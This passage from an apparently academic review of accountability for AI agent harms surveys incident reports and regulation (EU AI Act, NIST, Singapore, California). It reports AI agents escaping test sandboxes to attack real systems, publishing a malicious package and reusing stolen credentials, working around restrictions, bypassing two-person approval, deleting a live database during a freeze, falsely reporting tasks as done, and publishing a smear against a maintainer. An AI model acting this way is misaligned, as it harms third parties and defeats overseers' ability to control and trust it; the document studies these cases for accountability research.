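Vignette studies simplify how people assign responsibility in practice. A vignette states the facts in a paragraph and each participant answers alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers dispute the facts and then argue with one another. These participants also had nothing to lose, unlike managers, who may be protecting themselves when they decide whom to discipline. Benchmarks have a similar weakness because they supply one complete log of one failure. A real investigator may get part of a log from one company and nothing from another. Audita also needs a specific moment when the harm occurs, so it could not handle a hiring agent whose slight bias builds up over thousands of decisions.

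Within those limits, the experiments give mixed support to theories of diffuse responsibility. Adding a developer to the bank hack reduced the user's blame, as the problem of many hands would suggest. But the average ratings for the three parties add up to 187, compared with 123 for the user and the AI alone, so total blame did not fall. The moral crumple zone fits the ambiguous loan cases well but fits the bank hack badly, because the careless developer got more than twice as much blame as the user.

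A better test would give mock juries the case of the deleted veterinary records, let them blame any of the five parties, and show the agent's log to only half of the juries. If the juries that saw the log blamed the receptionist much less than the others did, missing evidence would be a large part of why people blame the receptionist.

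## Incident reports and case studies

Researchers supply the facts in an experiment, but after a real incident, someone has to find out what the agent did before anyone can be held accountable for it. The people who need to know often don't have the records.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* falls between an experiment and an incident report. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers worked with six agents and tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people can install on their own machines. Each had a virtual computer with few restrictions, an email account, a lasting memory and access to a chat server where other people and agents could write to it.

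The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, damaged their own systems and used computing resources without limit. It also describes five cases in which agents avoided failure, for example by refusing to help forge an email. In one of the failures, an agent trying to keep a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program. It never properly checked whether the information was gone.

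The researchers could establish what happened only because they both controlled the machines and kept the chat logs, which they published. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise, so anyone who relied on the agent's account would have got the facts wrong. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions. Unless someone had kept the earlier versions, an investigator who read the instructions later might find a rule that didn't exist at the time of the harm.

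*Agents of Chaos* uses the word "responsibility" only for people and institutions. It distinguishes an agent's owner, who sets it up and controls its permissions, from the model's provider and from everyone else who talks to the agent. When an agent obeys a stranger, the stranger made the request, the owner left the agent able to carry it out, and the provider trained a model that complied. The paper leaves unresolved who is responsible for the resulting harm and refers the question to lawyers and policymakers.

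In one of the eleven cases, someone posed as an agent's owner. A signed permission from the real owner, of the kind South and colleagues propose, might have helped. An identifier for the agent would not have helped, because the person's identity needed checking, not the agent's.

The researchers set out to cause failures, so the study is weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The agents were also less independent than the set-up suggests. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run.

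### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open cases. The agent filled in the form and falsely indicated that it might have information about an unsolved killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

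The police learned of the fake tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, labelled as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to the police, so detectives probably spent no time on it. The department still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives, as Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*.

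The evidence was split between the police, who had a form with nothing to connect it to Anthropic, and Anthropic, which had a transcript of the run. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that the transcript took so long to surface because Anthropic looked first for serious security breaches. Its transcript review began in July and only later turned to milder cases in which a model had used real websites in unintended ways.

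The tip was one of several such cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: running commands on somebody's server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to bypass a tool's limits. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

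Anthropic gave a fuller account than it had to, but outsiders can check very little of it. As Rijo points out, the report omits how many incidents the company found, how many transcripts it read and in what share of runs the behaviour appeared. It also leaves out the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public knows about Philadelphia because the police issued a press release. The only other party the report identifies is da.gd, a link-shortening service whose operator had contacted Anthropic.

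The police acted as a forum in Bovens's terms, because they received an explanation, asked questions and passed judgement. But Anthropic chose the known consequences itself. It changed its training and cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked.

### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic began the transcript review after OpenAI disclosed a more serious event, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. It found three in which Claude had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems, Fortune (2026) reports. The instructions had described the test environment as a simulation with no internet connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open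 connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to The Decoder, the package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. PyPI's own security systems removed the package. This monitoring by a tool provider ended that part of the harm quickly, and nobody at PyPI had to know that an AI agent was behind it. The developer found the incident later in its logs.

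An incomplete search can miss incidents that the logs recorded. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan, which it had delegated to an AI agent for speed, missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. One of them contained a fourth break-in, which had happened that January.

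Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. People could hardly have reviewed all the flagged transcripts, since at ten minutes each that would have taken about 1.5 million hours. But using Claude meant that an Anthropic model was looking for misconduct by Anthropic's models, which is a good reason to give some of the transcripts to an outsider.

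Anthropic tested whether Claude had attacked real systems only because it believed they were simulated, in which case most of the blame would lie with whoever left the connection open. It edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, then let the model continue. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This is a practical version of the method Hu and colleagues suggest for measuring a party's contribution, which is to replay a run with one part changed. The result doesn't clear the people who set up the original test, but it suggests that the model's own behavior was a second cause, which fixing the connection would not have removed. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could repeat the analysis.

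In nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise at the UK's AISI, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The internet access was deliberate this time, as AISI enabled it in all its cyber tests at the time. The model also ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's general-release models, so both organisations' choices mattered. AISI published its own report on 4 August and has since stopped enabling internet access as standard.

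*Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has also added a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test or reach the internet unexpectedly. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### A deleted database and a cloud failure

Probably the best-known incident with a commercial agent happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, quote the agent's report: "I deleted the entire database without permission". Stix and colleagues used the incident to compare definitions of loss of control.

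Lemkin found out soon after the deletion and knew which agent had done it and which company ran it. The agent's report of the deletion was accurate, but it also reported that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin then restored them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

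Responsibility for agent harm is rarely as easy to assign as it was here. Replit both built and ran the agent, the remedy was an ordinary engineering change that protected every customer, and the victim had a large audience. Someone without that audience, such as a clinic receptionist, might have waited much longer for a chief executive to respond.

The cause of an incident at Amazon was also disputed. Wang and colleagues describe how the company's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Amazon said the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. Both accounts could be accurate, since the agent took the action and a person had left it with the access to do so. But the term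 "user error" directs attention to the engineer and away from whoever decided that an agent should inherit an employee's access. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone predicts this kind of explanation. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent and had no means of disputing Amazon's explanation.

### An agent whose operator was unknown

In all the cases so far, a company, a public institute or a team of researchers acknowledged running the agent. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is Scott Shambaugh's first-hand account of dealing with an agent that had no visible owner. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an agent using the name MJ Rathbun, because the project wanted a human contributor for that task. The agent then researched him and published a blog post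 that accused him of prejudice and speculated about his insecurities.

People found the post within hours because it was public and linked from the discussion of the code. Public records showed what the agent had submitted and when, but not who had started it, what instructions it had or whether a person had told it to write the post. Because the agent ran on OpenClaw, there was no deployer to ask for this information.

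About a week later the operator came forward anonymously. The operator described the project as a social experiment, said that nobody had told the agent to attack Shambaugh or had read the post before it appeared, and released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file included an instruction not to back down when the agent believed it was right. The file is useful evidence, but OpenClaw agents can edit such files themselves, so it doesn't show who wrote that instruction. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

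Shambaugh therefore got an explanation, but he had no way to check it and nobody could sanction the person who gave it. This was the weakest outcome of any of these incidents, although the facts of the harm were the easiest to find.

The measures that researchers have proposed would have made very different contributions to these cases:

| Incident | Identifier | Activity log | Real-time monitoring |
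|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Yes: the police could have asked Anthropic about it in July | Anthropic had one, but the police heard nothing for 81 days | Yes: a form on a police website is easy to recognise |
| Harmful software package | Perhaps: PyPI could have warned the developer | Yes: it allowed Anthropic to test the model's excuse | Yes: PyPI's checks removed the package in an hour |
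| Deleted database | No: the victim knew whose agent it was | Yes: to check what the agent said about the damage | Yes, with a rule against deletions during a freeze |
| Cloud failure | No: Amazon ran the agent | Yes: to show how it got its access | Yes, if it enforced the two-person approval |
| Attack on the maintainer | Yes, if an intermediary held the operator's name | Only the operator could have kept a full one | Unlikely: nobody but the operator was in a position to watch |

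Monitoring does well in these cases partly because all five harms were sudden and broke a rule that somebody could have written in advance. An identifier matters mostly when the agent deals with strangers. Even then, Shambaugh would have learned from an anonymous identifier only that the code and the blog post came from the same source, which he already knew.

### What an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting schemes rely too much on public information, which leaves out the material most likely to explain an agent's behaviour, such as its written reasoning or its browsing history. Borrowing from safety engineering, they divide the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a hostile instruction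 hidden in a webpage. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request.

The false police tip could involve all three factors. Anthropic says most of the behaviours in its October report were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. If training encouraged this behaviour, the training is a system factor. The instruction to perform tasks on random live webpages is a contextual factor. Failing to recognise that real people read tip forms would be a cognitive factor. Each factor needs a different fix, and investigators could not tell from the form in the police records which fix to choose.

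Investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include some of this information and that developers and deployers keep the rest and provide it on request, because much of it is too sensitive to publish. This would have worked well in the incidents involving Replit or Anthropic, but it would help little for someone in Shambaugh's position, who would first have to find out whom to ask.

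### Who responds

Knowing who is responsible may not be enough either. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news coverage. The database's founders hoped that engineers would learn from it as airlines learn from accident records. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that press reports contain too little technical detail for this, and instead use the database to study how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after a harm.

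They found that the presence of an identifiable responsible party does not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether anyone responds, and how, depends heavily on who built the technology, who suffered the harm and how serious it was. The typical incidents in the database, such as Tesla crashes and deepfake scams, are very different from an office agent deleting the wrong files, so the pattern might differ for agents. Still, the finding is a reason not to rely mainly on identifiers for accountability. Identifiers remove one obstacle, but a company that can ignore a complaint from a known customer can still do so when a signed request is attached.

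### A taxonomy built from 695 incidents

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published the largest study of agent incidents so far. They examined how interaction between people and agents breaks down, and how these breakdowns change as agents do more between human decisions.

The researchers started from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. Many relevant records don't use the word "agent", so the search also covered the names of 98 agent products, the collections' own "agentic" tag, and the word "bot" in titles. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. The researchers checked each one against the linked news reports and excluded 255, most often because no real agent was involved. Two researchers who screened the same 50 candidates mostly agreed on which to keep.

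The remaining 695 incidents yielded 12 types of failure. One is boundary violation, in which an agent accesses or does more than its user understood they had delegated. Another is having no chance to intervene in time. The types belong to three stages: while people are using the agent, when something has gone wrong, and over longer periods. All 12 occurred both when people took part in every contribution the agent made and when the agent led the work. More autonomy changed the form of failures but created no new types. High-autonomy incidents included irreversible actions and harm to people who had never used the agent, as in the Amazon case.

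This is only moderate support for the conclusion that agency makes familiar harms larger and harder to trace without creating a new kind of harm. Wang and colleagues define an agent broadly enough to include Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for a journalist in 2023. They also had to sort autonomy into just two levels, because incident reports rarely record whether an agent needed approval, ran in the background or kept a memory, which are the details an investigator would ask for first.

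To test their search, the researchers checked a sample of 280 records it had excluded and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the 2,775 excluded records would contain about 230 relevant incidents, so the study's 695 incidents are roughly three-quarters of the relevant ones in the two collections. All 23 fit the study's existing types of failure.

More worryingly, the collections probably miss many incidents. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, one collection had 20 and the other had 16, but only six were in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The same formula gives 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 53 incidents, of which the collections together had found 30. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, but both rely on the press and are likely to catch the same famous cases, so the true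 number is probably higher. Even that number would exclude the kinds of incidents that never reach the press.

### Harm that never becomes an incident

Entries can also omit later findings. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists three affected organisations between April and July and attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. Eight days after the entry's date, Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, from January, and evidence that the model would attack even with clearer signs that the targets were real. A researcher who used such summaries to count causes would classify the case as a configuration error.

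Incident collections also favor companies that don't report incidents. Anthropic appears so often in this section largely because it searched its transcripts and published what it found. A company that never looks has no incidents to report, so a ranking by fewest incidents would place it above companies that look.

The most serious gap in the collections is harm that no one notices as a distinct event. To be recorded as an incident, a harm needs a date, a victim who notices it and usually a journalist who reports it. A deleted database meets all three conditions. The hospital risk score affected far more people but met none of them for years, until an audit exposed its bias. The taxonomy's third stage includes some slow failures, such as when people gradually stop checking an agent that usually works, but these entered the collections only because something eventually went visibly wrong.

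A slightly biased hiring agent would probably never appear in either collection, because no rejected applicant would know there was anything to report. To find that harm, someone would have to sample ordinary runs from many companies, including runs everyone involved thought had gone well.

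## What laws, standards and courts require

Sampling ordinary runs from many companies is possible only if the companies keep records and someone can make them hand them over. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the power to demand records, and from December 2027 it will require logs for some agents. Most other official texts about agents are drafts or voluntary guidance.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

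The AI Act regulates agents mainly through rules written for other software. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act does not treat agents as a separate category. An agent usually qualifies as an AI system and usually contains a general-purpose AI model, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, mentions "Agentic AI" once, in a list of codes that describe what certification bodies are qualified to assess.

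The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment and decisions about public benefits, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. More agency does not make a system high-risk, but the Commission can consider the underlying model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether that model poses a systemic risk.

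Most of the agents in the earlier examples would therefore escape the logging duty:

| Agent | High-risk? | Duty to keep logs | Duty to tell people they face an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring agent | Yes | From 2 December 2027 | Yes, when it interviews applicants |
| City benefits agent | Yes | From 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for older systems | Yes, if it talks with claimants |
| Travel booking agent | No | None | Yes if it phones a hotel, no if it only uses a website |
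| Letting company's agents | Probably not | None | Probably not for a one-way letter |
| Veterinary office agent | No | None | Probably not, as the staff know what it is |

### Logs

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events that help people spot risks and major modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name.

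The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for hiring agents, so a hiring agent's log might comply without showing which agent delegated a task or what a manager saw before approving it, although an investigator would want both. The article also doesn't require logs to be protected against tampering.

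Providers must keep the logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and the same minimum applies to deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some systems. Data protection law can change the period, and banks keep their logs under financial rules.

Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough for the wrong eviction notice and the false police tip, which each took about three months to surface. It is too short for a slight hiring bias that takes years to notice. Each party is also only required to keep the logs it controls, so a company using an agent may have no logs to keep if the agent's trajectories sit on the provider's servers.

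These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The July amendments moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendments did not change the wording of the logging and oversight articles.

The new timetable also exempts any high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start, until its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model share the exemption. A company could therefore launch a hiring agent in November 2027 and sell it for years without the required logs. But agents change often, so the exemption may not last. Replacing the underlying language model should probably count as a significant change, since it can greatly alter how an agent behaves.

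### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Under the Commission's text, the deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A receptionist who has to check 2,140 records before Monday has neither the authority nor the support that the rule requires. If the veterinary agent were high-risk, the clinics could not meet their duty by pointing to the receptionist's click. The rule therefore offers some protection against moral crumple zones, though it does not specify how much support is enough.

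Deployers must also monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties do not require anyone to monitor every action in real time or approve each step. They start on the same dates as the logging rules.

Deployers will also have to tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes or helps make decisions about them. A rejected applicant would know that an agent was involved, but not whether it was biased.

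### Telling people they face an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act* gives an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

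DLA Piper (2026) reports that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require an agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The article itself requires only the first disclosure. The second is the Commission's interpretation, which courts need not follow, although a company that ignored it would take a risk.

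If a provider cannot rule out that its agent will interact with people, it should build in a disclosure that the agent is AI from the start. The law firm Gleiss Lutz adds that, at key steps, agents should remind the people instructing them that they are AI. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives practical examples in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*. The notice must come at the first contact. A line in the terms of service or a watermark is not enough, and "I am a digital assistant" is too vague. Programming assistants, and office assistants for trained staff, generally need no notice because their users know they are using AI.

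Most agents in the 2025 *AI Agent Index* had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Any that interact with people in the EU must now disclose this, unless it is obvious.

The Commission excludes communication between machines from this duty, so websites have no right under this article to know when a program is using them, for example to book travel. Signing web requests therefore remains voluntary. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. This requirement has applied to older systems since 2 December 2026. It does not cover output that only other machines will process, so it would exclude most tool calls.

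The Act exempts free, open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or disclosure article (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026). Individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers. The anonymous operator whose agent attacked a Matplotlib maintainer might therefore have no duties under the Act, even in Europe, if the "social experiment" counted as personal use.

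### One company's agent on another company's model

A company that sells an agent under its own name is the agent's provider, even if another company supplies the language model. HubSpot would be the provider of Breeze, its business customers would be deployers, and OpenAI would have separate duties as the maker of the model.

If a customer turns a general office agent into a hiring agent, Article 25 makes the customer the provider, with all the duties for high-risk systems. The original provider loses that role but must help the new one. The July amendments clarify that this help includes sufficient documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. However, the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms could therefore leave the customer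 with the duties but without the information needed to meet them, which comes close to what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability.

Companies that supply models, tools or services for a high-risk system must also sign a written agreement with its provider on what information and access they will give. Open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. The amendments added fines for breaking either rule. Such agreements would help with auditing an agent whose parts come from several companies, though they give access to the provider, not to outside auditors.

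Enforcement is also divided between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT Agent. National authorities supervise most of the others, including agents like Breeze. Both have had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to a European Commission press release (2026). The AI Office can inspect premises and order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data. It can impose penalties up to five years after an infringement, but a company may lawfully delete its logs before then, so the AI Office has to order their preservation early.

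The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, but the provider of a hiring or benefits agent does this assessment itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside body to assess them.

Victims can seek compensation under other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective software liable without proof of fault, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers lost data only if the data were not for professional use, so the veterinary clinics would have to rely on their contract.

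### NIST's work on agent identity

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency whose guidance is mostly voluntary, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST also asked for information about agent security.

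Its most relevant text is the draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to show how companies could tell agents apart from people, limit what agents may do, link each agent to the user it acts for, log the agent's actions under its own identity and track the data it used. The project would start from existing standards, chiefly OAuth and OpenID Connect.

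So far the draft consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to make logs of an agent's actions and intent tamper-proof. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The planned result is a voluntary practice guide with worked examples.

The project also postpones the hardest case, agents that arrive from untrusted outside sources. Booth and colleagues limit it to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can see and control them. The guide could have helped Amazon stop its Kiro agent from inheriting an engineer's access, but it would not help a supplier who receives unwanted orders from a stranger's agent.

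### California

Some American states have binding rules that apply to agents, and California has several. Its bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. People who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. The law is narrower than the EU's rule because it requires an intent to mislead.

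Another Californian law, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can still argue that others were at fault. The law does not settle how to divide liability among the companies involved.

California's employment regulations also require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. That is far more useful for investigating a biased hiring agent than the EU's six-month requirement.

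### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and addresses agents more directly than anything in the AI Act. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before they deploy it, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life and give users the information they need to act responsibly.

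The framework holds organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee those agents, accountable for what the agents do. It recommends that organisations divide responsibilities clearly among their staff and with outside developers and suppliers. People should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and organisations should check that this oversight works. The framework also recommends giving agents their own identities, testing them before release and monitoring them afterwards.

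For the veterinary clinics, this advice would have been more useful than the AI Act, because the advice applies whether or not a use is high-risk. Someone following it would have asked beforehand who should check a permanent deletion. But the framework sets no penalty for a company that ignores the advice.

### Amazon against Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California over whether a shopping agent must identify itself to a website. Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar state law. It alleged that Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' password-protected accounts disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity continued after Amazon told it to stop. Amazon argued that agents should identify themselves so that a shop can decide whether to admit them.

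Perplexity replied that Comet acts for a customer, with that customer's permission, and so should have the same access as the customer. It accused Amazon of protecting its own advertising and shopping tools.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She accepted that Amazon could probably show that a customer's permission was not enough without Amazon's authorisation. An appeals court paused the order within days. Neither decision was a final judgment on Amazon's claims.

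If Amazon ultimately wins, a website could require agents to identify themselves before entering, and could still refuse those that do. Even then, agents would have no general duty to carry an identifier. The case therefore raises concerns about gatekeeping as much as traceability, because a shop that sells its own assistant has a commercial reason to keep rivals out, whatever they disclose.

### Whether research shaped the rules

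Several of these rules resemble accountability researchers' proposals, but the dates and citations give little sign of direct influence. The European Commission proposed automatic logs to make high-risk AI systems traceable in April 2021, two years before Chan and colleagues wrote about agentic systems, so the resemblance probably reflects older ideas about record-keeping in product safety.

Booth and colleagues cite technical standards and other NIST guidance but no accountability research. Their plan to link a user to an agent through OAuth closely resembles South and colleagues' plan, but both groups could easily have started from OAuth because it was already the usual way to delegate access. The EU guidelines call for an agent to disclose whom it acts for. This matches part of an agent card, but a human agent would normally be expected to disclose it too.

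The table sets the proposals against the rules described here:

| | European Union | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Required: a notice to people. Recommended: whom the agent acts for. Absent: identification to websites | Required: disclosure by some bots in California. Otherwise absent, with a NIST draft | Recommended |
| Logs | Required for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Required for employers' automated decisions in California. Otherwise absent, with a NIST draft | Recommended |
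| Monitoring | Required for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Absent | Recommended |
| Audits | Required for high-risk systems from December 2027, mostly by the provider itself | Required for some hiring tools in New York City. Otherwise absent | Recommended, as testing |
| Named responsibility | Required: duties for providers and deployers, and assigned overseers for high-risk systems | Absent, though California bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Recommended |

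## How the accountability and safety communities took up the work

Influence among researchers is easier to trace than influence on lawmakers, who can write rules that resemble a research proposal without having read it. Author lists, acknowledgments, references and conference programmes provide evidence of what researchers took from one another. This evidence is available for two communities: the accountability researchers who meet at FAccT and AIES, and the AI safety researchers who try to make advanced systems behave as intended, many of whom worry about catastrophe.

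### A paper for two audiences

The 2023 FAccT paper on increasingly agentic systems tried to address both the accountability and safety communities. Of its 22 authors, 14 worked at Cambridge, seven at Canadian universities and institutes, and one at Berkeley. One author, Shalaleh Rismani, also helped write the list of five types of harm that accountability researchers use.

Chan and colleagues wrote mainly in the vocabulary of fairness research. They addressed the "FATE community" (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), stressed harm to marginalised groups, and linked each harm they anticipated to that community's earlier work. They also took the ideas of reward hacking and instrumental goals from safety research, and included both "safety" and "FATE" among the paper's keywords. They did not use the term "existential risk" in their argument, and they discussed the ideas most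 familiar to safety researchers last, under the heading of harms yet to be identified.

The funding listed in the acknowledgments is also mixed. Alan Chan received money from Open Philanthropy and the Effective Ventures Foundation, and Yawen Duan from Longview Philanthropy. All three funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. Other authors had a Marshall Scholarship, a British research fellowship or a grant from the Leverhulme Trust. Readers who distrust effective altruism may want to know about these ties, but the acknowledgments credit the money to individuals, so they do not show that any funder commissioned the paper or influenced its conclusions.

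The paper recommended audits, simulations, better documentation and ways to measure agency. It also suggested limits on computing power, an agency modelled on the US drug regulator to approve algorithms, and democratic control over data. It did not propose identifiers, activity logs or real-time monitoring.

### Agents in the conference programmes

Few FAccT papers were about AI agents at first. This count includes papers whose titles use "agent" to mean software that acts, and excludes chatbots and the economist's sense of the word. In 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents* was the only one of about 175 accepted papers that qualified. In 2025, five of about 217 had "agent" in the title, but one was about chatbots and another treated regulation as a principal-agent problem, which leaves three, or 1.4%. Four titles that year contained "AI safety" or "AI alignment", so FAccT was accepting papers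 on safety topics that were not about agents.

The rule misses papers that describe agents in other words. In 2024, for example, one paper was about language models that made military and diplomatic decisions in simulations, and another was about whether users should trust advanced AI assistants. With both included, the 2024 share is still below 2%.

The three papers from 2025 share no authors with the 2023 paper. Judging by their titles, they apply older questions to agents: whether agents' decisions reveal bias, when people should take part in moral decisions, and whether an agent's reasons make people conform. None is about identifying or logging agents. The 2025 AIES programme included Timaite and Castelle's criticism of the word "agency" and a paper on accountability in networks of agents.

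Later work responded to the 2023 framing in different ways. *Visibility into AI Agents* kept the concern with delayed and diffuse harm but shifted its focus from limits on agents to information about them. The first AI Agent Index used the framing's four characteristics of agency to choose which systems to include, and the second replaced them with four conditions of its own. Timaite and Castelle rejected the idea that agency is a quantity inside a program.

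*Visibility into AI Agents* is weak evidence that the idea spread to new people. Three of its 12 authors had co-written the 2023 paper, and the 2023 acknowledgments thank two more. Four of the 12, including Chan, listed their affiliation as the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute that works on advanced AI policy. Chan was the only one of the Canadian authors who took part. Five of the 12 also co-wrote the 2024 FAccT paper that argued for giving auditors more than question-and-answer access. A small, well-connected group therefore wrote much of the early FAccT work relevant to tracing agents.

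By 2026 the subject had a firmer place at FAccT, where Staufer and colleagues presented the second Index, but it was not central. The programme chairs counted 40 papers that year whose main focus was "power and practice". None of the 21 workshops and other sessions in the conference's track for critique and outside voices was about agents. Tegan Maharaj, who co-led the 2023 project, helped organise a session there on how communities could evaluate AI themselves.

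### Objections to the focus on agents

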